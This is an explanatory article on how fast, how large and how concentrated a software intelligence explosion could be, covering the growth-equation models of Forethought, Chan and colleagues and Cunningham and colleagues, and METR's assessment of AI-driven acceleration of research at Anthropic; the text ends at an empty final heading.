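# How fast, how large and how concentrated could a software intelligence explosion be?

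## What is a software intelligence explosion, and how are its speed, scale and concentration measured?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software so fast that years of AI progress happen in months or less, while the stock of computer chips stays roughly the same. The mathematician I. J. Good put forward the underlying idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

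In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that has published much of the recent work on the subject, the philosopher Toby Ord spells out a step that Good left implicit. The design step repeats, with each system building a better one. But such a chain can continue indefinitely without exploding. If each new system takes twice as long to build as the last and is only a little better, improvement continues but slows down.

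Yudkowsky's central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) was how much further improvement each improvement leads to. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If the number is below one, the reaction dies out, which corresponds to an AI "fizzle" in which each gain leads to a smaller one. He described a number around one as "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and a number well above one as an intelligence explosion, which he thought likely. Recent work studies the same question using a growth equation whose key parameter is the returns to research effort.

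*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The explosion is software-driven if advances in software alone produce it. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

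Chan and colleagues distinguish an intelligence explosion from "self-sustaining acceleration", Cunningham and colleagues' term for any case where AI systems can keep progress accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. An explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, but a very gentle acceleration can be self-sustaining too. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that a precise operational definition is left to future work. Whether a particular speed-up counts as an explosion is therefore partly a matter of convention, and it is more useful to ask how fast and how large it would be.

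### Why software could move faster than hardware

Hardware progress means better chips and more of them. Software progress means improvement from any other source: algorithms, training data, code, fine-tuning after a model's main training run, and techniques that let a model reason for longer before it answers.

Software and hardware improvements differ most in how long each round takes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that fine-tuning and similar enhancements take much less. A company that has improved its software can use the better system for the next improvement almost at once. A new chip technology takes many months to have an effect, because factories must adopt it and then produce a stock of chips. Building new factories takes years.

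The delay between rounds can greatly affect the speed of growth, as Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear reactor shows. In the first man-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and the reaction would have died out without them. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster with the same return per round.

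Yudkowsky makes the same point about investment. If the investor can keep reinvesting, a return of 1.001-fold in an hour is vastly better than a return of 100-fold in a year, because the hourly return compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the year. That condition matters because, as Yudkowsky accepts, improvements to code will at some point run out.

Holding the chips constant is a simplification. Davidson and Houlden, who simulate software intelligence explosions in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), call it conservative because companies would probably keep buying chips, which would add to progress. Explosions that also include progress in chip design and production are possible, but they would start more slowly and involve more countries.

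### The units

Quantities in this field grow by multiplication, so researchers measure their growth in factors. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a thousandfold gain. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. With a doubling time of three months, a quantity grows sixteenfold in a year.

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A developer with twice the chips, and software that needs a third of the computation for the same result, has six times the effective compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that the effective compute used in AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year and that software supplied half of recent progress, which implies that software and chips each contributed a factor of roughly three a year.

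The software level, written A, is the software part by itself. In the simplest case, A doubles when the same result takes half the computation. But new systems can also do things that older ones could not do at all, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how to weigh such gains against savings in computation. Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as one doubling if it helps AI research as much as doubling the number of AI systems at work. This conversion is speculative. They put the recent doubling time of software at three months, while Chan and colleagues, who count the computation needed for training, use 4.5 months. Part of that gap comes from the difference in units.

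Most of the modelling starts from full automation of AI research, the point at which AI can do every task of the human researchers at an AI company. (Forethought's papers call such a system ASARA.) Full automation could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better system or with a million far better ones, so Davidson and Houlden assume a specific amount of research labour. They replace each researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900 and gives a company with 1,000 researchers the equivalent of 900,000. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's systems.

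### Speed, scale and concentration

Speed is the pace of AI progress compared with the recent pace. Scale is the total improvement reached before the acceleration fades, usually given in orders of magnitude. A slower explosion can be larger if it lasts longer. Suppose the recent pace is tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. Ten times that pace for four months yields a bit over three orders of magnitude, while three times that pace for four years yields twelve.

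Forethought takes seriously the possibility that a software explosion could be fast but short. In its "bumpy" scenario, rapid progress slows after about three orders of magnitude, and further large gains have to wait for better chips and more factories. Forethought equates three orders of magnitude with roughly one jump the size of that between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. That would be a lot to absorb within months, but far less than unlimited growth.

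Concentration is the degree to which one developer or state holds the resulting capability and the power it brings. It has no agreed unit. Possible measures include the time by which a follower trails the leader and the gap in effective compute between them. The same time lag can correspond to very different compute gaps. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a leader three months ahead has about 1.8 times the follower's effective compute. If growth is ten times as fast, or tenfold every 1.2 months, the same three-month lead means having about 300 times as much.

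But if the explosion ends after three orders of magnitude, a follower on the same path reaches the same plateau three months later and the gap closes. So a fast explosion can give the leader an enormous but brief advantage. A large explosion also need not lead to concentration if several developers automate their research at about the same time, or if methods and models spread quickly. Chan and colleagues mention that such diffusion could help preserve checks on power. Forethought's worry about a single dominant company applies to an explosion large enough for the leader to pull very far ahead.

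### Counting in years of progress

Orders of magnitude mean little to most readers, so researchers convert them into years of progress at the recent pace. For example, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

Davidson and Houlden count hardware and software progress together. Their main result is that a software explosion would probably (about a 60% chance) compress more than three years of this combined progress into less than one year. Hardware normally contributes half of the progress, but it stays constant in their simulation, so software has to produce all of it. Three years of progress on their count are therefore equivalent to six years of software progress.

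Chan and colleagues measure only software progress. They calculate that it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if the returns to research effort stay near the values estimated from past data and nothing else slows it. A year's worth of software progress would then take about five weeks. If software accounts for half of recent AI progress and chips contribute no further progress, AI progress as a whole would be only five times faster, and a year's worth would take about ten weeks. Comparing "a year in five weeks" with "three years in one year" without this conversion overstates the difference between them by a factor of two.

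The five-week figure is also not directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's results, because it describes the pace at one moment while they report progress summed over a whole year. Chan and colleagues reach their figure by adding up nine doublings of A, each taking 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months and all nine together take about 17. At the old pace, nine doublings would have taken a little over 40 months. So by the time software is improving more than ten times as fast as it used to, its average pace since full automation has been only about 2.4 times the old one, because most of the acceleration comes at the end.

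The two papers also share an author, Tom Davidson, so where they agree they should not count as two independent opinions.

### Guesses, estimates and bounds

Earlier writers differed widely on speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how long the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence might take. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, lists three possibilities: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Davidson and Houlden read him as uncertain overall, but as finding days or weeks plausible.

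Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might spend "months or years, or days or seconds" improving itself before it reaches superintelligence. He thought seconds were possible because processors perform billions of operations per second, while a neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover from firing, so a second is potentially a long time for a machine. He gave no figure for the explosion as a whole. The economist Robin Hanson expected something more gradual, with the world economy taking between a month and a year to double. A year is about 30 million seconds, so these arguments left the speed of an explosion very uncertain.

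Davidson and Houlden used a simulation to estimate the probability of different speeds. They chose a plausible range for each parameter of their model, then ran it many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. In about 60% of runs, more than three years of progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. Different ranges would give different percentages, and Davidson and Houlden caution against putting much faith in the exact figures.

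A bound is a limit that holds whatever values the parameters turn out to have, which makes it a stronger claim than a probability estimate. A 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in one year is therefore not a bound at ten. Davidson and Houlden also write that progress won't be thirty times faster "absent a major paradigm shift", which sounds more like a bound but rests on their assumptions. Thirty years of progress in one year would take thirty orders of magnitude of improvement in software, and they assume that between six and sixteen are available. They say that this range is partly guesswork, and their model doesn't cover a paradigm shift.

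An appendix to Forethought's essay on the three types of explosion comes closest to giving a bound on speed. At the recent pace, effective compute grows a thousandfold in about 150 weeks. If it doubled every day, the same growth would take ten days, which is about 100 times faster. Forethought chose a day because developers could build and test some enhancements to a trained model in that time. It presents this as reasoning about theoretical limits, not as an estimate, and says the true maximum might be higher, so 100 times is not a strict upper bound.

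When its parameters imply acceleration, the growth equation predicts infinite progress in a finite time. Chan and colleagues point out that this is impossible because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and physical hardware can only run so fast. Speed must therefore have some limit, but none of these authors gives a firm number for it.

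## How does the feedback loop work?

Better AI software gives a company more research labour for the next round of improvement, but improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress speeds up if research labour grows faster than this difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs a single AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so each doubling takes longer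 than the last and progress slows.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. Ideas still get harder to find, but the work per doubling grows by only half each time while the workforce doubles. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and an infinite series of them would take eight months in total. The boundary between the two cases is where the work also doubles each time, so that every doubling takes two months and growth is ordinary exponential growth.

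### The growth equation

The standard model puts the same idea into one equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the software level, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising at a given moment. E is effective research labour, the number of researchers weighted by how much each one gets done.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more progress researchers make when more of them work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Growth economists usually put λ at 1 or below because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers.

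The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find, which economists call "fishing out". Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of A:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

With the same researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so the growth rate halves if β is 1.

The equation comes from growth economics, where A stands for the technology of a whole economy. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones objected to earlier models in which a larger research effort permanently raised the growth rate, because the record of the industrialised economies did not fit that prediction. In his version, long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows, because a growing population can supply ever more researchers.

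The equation shows why. The growth rate stays constant only if E^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of E

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones calls a relation of this kind the essence of "semi-endogenous" growth theory. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. When A and research effort both grow steadily, r is the number of times A doubles each time research effort doubles. In Forethought's toy example, where λ is 1, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

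As long as humans do the research, better software doesn't by itself increase the number of researchers. If a company stopped hiring, A would keep rising, but its growth rate would fall.

### What full automation changes

After full automation, the number of researchers depends on the software. If A doubles because each AI system needs half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many systems. Ord writes this as research labour equals computing power times software efficiency. With computing power fixed, E is simply a constant times A:

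E = k · A

Putting this into the growth equation gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (kA)^λ = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, k^λ. Dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

growth rate = c · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as A rises, so each doubling is shorter than the last. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays the same. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The condition that λ exceeds β is the same as the condition that r exceeds 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent in the equation before, 1+λ−β. That is a different number, although it passes 1 at the same point.)

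The step from A to E is much more straightforward for efficiency gains than for capability gains. A developer that learns to train more efficiently can use the gain to build a more capable system instead of running more copies of the old one. Getting from A to E then requires knowing how many ordinary researchers the more capable system is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that this number also rises in proportion to A, and admit that the assumption is questionable.

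The model could be too pessimistic. Ord says it really describes a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since developers can also work on making their systems more intelligent and would presumably do so where that was worthwhile. A very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, and Ho and Whitfill remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world.

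But Ho and Whitfill also give a reason r could be lower. If the model measured progress by intelligence rather than efficiency, its output would plausibly have grown much more slowly in the past, which implies smaller returns to the same research effort. So it isn't clear whether accounting for intelligence properly would raise or lower the estimate of r.

Progress can accelerate even if doubling A less than doubles research labour. Suppose that doubling A multiplies research labour by 2^q instead of 2. Progress then accelerates only if q·λ exceeds β. With the values that Chan and colleagues use (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), q has to exceed about 0.72, so each doubling of A must increase research labour by at least 65%. Below that threshold, progress slows down over time even though r is well above 1.

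### The 17-month example

Chan and colleagues get these two values by averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates are very uncertain, as the later discussion of diminishing returns explains, but they illustrate the calculation.

The difference λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 1/1.31, or about 76%, as long. As mentioned earlier, Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. They round this up to nine doublings and add up their lengths:

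4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The table follows A through these doublings, with each length calculated from the unrounded ratio.

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation | Software level A (start = 1) | Pace at the end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 | 6.6 |
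| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 | 11.4 |

At ten times the old pace, a year's worth of software progress takes five weeks. But a year after full automation, the pace is still less than three times the old one.

The example depends on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio r, so an estimate of r above 1 leaves much uncertainty about how quickly progress would accelerate. A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. That is the opposite of stepping on toes, and Ord gives 1 as the maximum. If λ is 1 and β is lower in proportion, so that r stays at about 1.39, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, with the same r, it takes about 44 months.

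### How many automated researchers?

The 17-month example starts from today's pace, so it treats the first automated workforce as no more productive than the human researchers it replaces. Chan and colleagues' own estimate suggests that this workforce could be far larger.

They count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5·10^5 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Treating that as one researcher's working day gives

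10^13 / (5·10^5) = 2·10^7

or about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way in the number of tokens per researcher-day. If a day's work takes 5·10^6 tokens, the workforce is 2·10^6, or 2 million. If it takes only 5·10^4, the workforce is 2·10^8, or 200 million.

The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, based partly on the company's chips and partly on ChatGPT usage. It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens per working day, which gives 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a human an hour, which gives between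 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, and Chan and colleagues' estimate is not an independent check on it because they use the same method. Even the low end is large compared with the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI thought the leading AI companies employed in total, many of whom are not researchers. But the figures count all the tokens a company can generate, and using them all this way would leave none for its customers.

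The estimate also assumes, as noted earlier, that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's systems. The first expert-level systems may need to "think" for much longer. Forethought considers a case in which a system needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million systems would then do only as much work as a few thousand human experts, and full automation would at first change very little.

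Such high costs would probably not last. Chan and colleagues cite data showing that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If running costs fell at those rates, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold in about eight months to two years. Better hardware caused part of the fall in prices, so software improvements alone would take longer.

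### The jump and the acceleration

Full automation replaces human researchers with a much larger automated workforce, which increases E once and makes the pace of progress jump. After that, the feedback loop determines whether the pace rises further or falls. The jump doesn't depend on r, so rapid progress after full automation is not by itself evidence of an explosion.

Forethought's calculations illustrate the difference. They leave out the stepping-on-toes effect and start just after the jump, when A doubles in a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Despite this slowdown, A rises about 30-fold in a bit under a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

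A jump would also make the later acceleration happen sooner. If it tripled the pace in Chan and colleagues' example, the first doubling would take 1.5 months instead of 4.5, and the pace would exceed ten times today's after four to five months instead of 17.

However, the growth equation is a poor guide to the size of the jump. If 20 million automated researchers replaced 2,000 human ones, E would rise 10,000-fold. With λ at 1.40, the pace would rise about 400,000-fold, and the first doubling of A would take half a minute. Forethought's rough estimate is far more modest, with the doubling time falling from about six months to one or two months.

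### Why the equation reaches infinity

When λ exceeds β, each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the 17-month example, the doublings take a total of 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or about 19 months. The software level would become infinite less than two months after the pace reached ten times today's.

Whatever the particular values, the pace in such a model reaches ten times its starting value after 90% of the time to infinity has passed, and a hundred times after 99%. In the example, the step from ten times to a hundred times therefore takes less than two months. The equation is least likely to hold near the end, when the pace it predicts is highest.

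Ord writes that he isn't sure anyone in the field believes the software level will actually become infinite. He compares the model to exponential growth, which often describes the beginning of a process well until some limit bends the curve into an S. The growth equation could similarly fit for only a short time, but A rises so quickly in that time that the equation might still describe a gain of many orders of magnitude. Ord also objects to the form of the equation, which is covered in the discussion of waiting times.

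Ho and Whitfill are more sceptical about applying the model to an intelligence explosion. Economists built it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while an explosion would raise research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model also sets no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, although even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by Phil Trammell in which the current software level limits how much extra research effort can achieve at once. This rules out an instant leap, but the alternative's parameters are harder to estimate.

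In the model, chips only run AI researchers, although those researchers would also need chips for their experiments. Chan and colleagues also leave out training data. The equation keeps λ and β constant, although r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches whatever limits exist. It also assumes that AI can do every research task from the start.

Finally, in the model, every improvement adds to the workforce immediately. In the 17-month example, every doubling from the third onward takes less than the roughly three months needed to train a leading AI model. Developers would have to make those gains by repeatedly improving an AI model they had already trained, or make training much faster.

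## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration is due to AI.

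According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary of the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

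### A doubling, give or take

METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

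Other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR estimates a factor of about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

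The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That conclusion is hard to defend given the newer internal models. Outsiders who follow public releases may therefore notice an acceleration only months after it begins.

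The factor of 1.9 covers hardware and software together. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so the extra progress must have come from software. If software supplied half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, then compute still contributes 0.5 of the 1.9, and software's contribution has risen from 0.5 to 1.4. Software would be improving about 2.8 times as fast as before. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for the overall factor, the same calculation gives 1.8 times.

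METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the total pace to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level.

This puts Anthropic very close to a threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet"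 it. METR's numbers are too uncertain to show which is right.

METR had already questioned Anthropic's position on an earlier set of models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

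### What the companies report

Chan and colleagues report that Claude's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number of lines each engineer added to the company's code per day rose about eightfold over roughly the same period.

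Judging by these two figures, Claude seems to have mostly written additional code. If an engineer now produces eight times as many lines as in 2024 and AI writes 80% of them, the engineer still writes 1.6 times as many lines as in 2024. Some of the additional code is no doubt useful, but lines of code are a poor measure of research progress.

A newer measure covers research work as a whole. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The first of these uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the third level, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the fourth, where AI "leads",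 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work. More than 90% of the work was at the third level or higher, and none was fully autonomous. Mint reports that Claude led less than 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues report 1% in March. These figures are compatible, and both imply that the rise took about half a year.

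According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model-development tasks in its internal records of July 2026, which it sorted into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The index therefore relies on Claude to assess Claude's contribution. The tasks may also include work that nobody would have done without cheap AI labour.

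OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds the models useful, but it only measures compute use, so it doesn't show how much the models have sped up research.

Staff estimates are far higher than the measured change in pace. In informal polls and interviews at Anthropic, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Technical workers surveyed by METR put the figure at only 1.4 to 2 times.

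People seem to be bad at estimating this. METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of it, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. But even accurate answers would not show that research as a whole had sped up twelvefold, because research depends on more than individual productivity.

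### Why 80% of the code is not five times the research

If AI writes 80% of the code, people have only a fifth of it left to write, but research would go five times as fast only if it consisted entirely of writing code.

A research project might take 100 working days, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI writes 80% of the code instantly, coding falls to 8 days and the project to 68, making it about 1.5 times as fast. If people need 12 days to review the AI's code, the project takes 80 days and the speed-up falls to 1.25. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and nobody reviewed it, the other 60 days of work would remain, limiting the speed-up to about 1.7.

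This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the parts of a process that have not become faster limit the speed of the whole. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much code.

The example leaves out two things that make the true effect larger. Researchers who supervise AI agents can run several projects at once, so total output can grow more than the speed of any one project. AI has also begun to help with the other 60 days. When Anthropic compared researchers' decisions about their work with Claude's, Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours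 or days.

### Tests that have become too easy

METR also measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2023, models could handle only tasks that take people a few seconds, but the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days.

METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to show whether there has been an acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, which was "at least" 16 hours and at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If the model completes nearly all the tasks, its limit could be 20 hours or 200. Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive because people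 have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

Other tests have the same problem. CORE-Bench measures whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had reached the top of the scale. An index that combines many benchmarks can stay useful for longer because its makers can keep adding harder ones, which is one reason METR's assessment relies on an index.

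### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

According to Cunningham and colleagues, whether AI progress can keep accelerating without more staff or chips depends on how much a better model increases research effort and how much that added effort improves the next model. Such acceleration does not require full automation.

Their condition has three factors:

r × (increase in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better software) > 1

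This extends the earlier condition that q·λ must exceed β, where q is how strongly research labour responds to the software level A. The second and third factors together make up q, and research effort now also includes the computing power used for experiments.

For r, Cunningham and colleagues compare two growth rates. They take A to have tripled every year and research effort to have tripled as well, so r is 1. For the third factor they use the relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, on the assumption that better software has the same effect as more compute. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7 (the number e), or by 4.5 points per doubling. The threshold for the remaining factor is then

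1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

To meet the condition, each additional index point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet it if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To see how close Anthropic is, they look at the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the beginning of that period and a fourfold one at the end. The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey about Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, it gives

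ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9% per point, well below the threshold. Multiplied by 6.5, this makes q about 0.56, so a doubling of A would raise research effort by a bit less than half when it would have to double.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point. But they also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% figure. Two of the nine authors wrote in a separate note, METR (2026), that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

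An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Anthropic's staff reported productivity gains of about six times with Mythos 5 and 12 times with the newest internal model. Taken literally, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if fewer than about 4.5 index points separate the two models. But METR's criticism of staff surveys also applies to these reports, and a gain in human productivity produces a smaller gain in total research effort. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

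METR's finding of a doubled pace is consistent with the 9% estimate. Suppose that q is 0.56 and r is 1, and that staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates. AI then adds to research effort, which improves AI, which adds a further, smaller amount of effort. In the growth equation, this loop eventually multiplies the growth rate of A by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. The pace of software progress can therefore more than double without progress being self-sustaining. It would slow down again if staff and computing power stopped growing.

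### The present pace and the pace after full automation

METR's range of about 1.3 to 3 puts a rough limit on the current speed-up at one company. It applies to well-specified tasks, for which benchmarks exist. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration plausible, in which AI improves quickly at tasks with easily checked results, such as coding and mathematics, and more slowly in abilities that are harder to test.

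The range is weak evidence of how fast research would go after full automation, because people still direct the research at Anthropic and much of the acceleration comes from using AI as an assistant. In the 100-day example, automating the coding saves at most 40 days, however good the AI becomes. Full automation would also affect the other 60 days, but we can't tell by how much from a speed-up measured beforehand. The AI workforce could also become much larger. Anthropic's most-used internal platform ran about 30,000 agents at a time in August, according to Mint, while estimates for a fully automated workforce at a leading developer are in the millions.

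Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this extrapolation naive. One doubling of the pace doesn't establish that another will follow. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi points out, so outsiders have to rely almost entirely on METR's judgement about them.

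### What outsiders still cannot see

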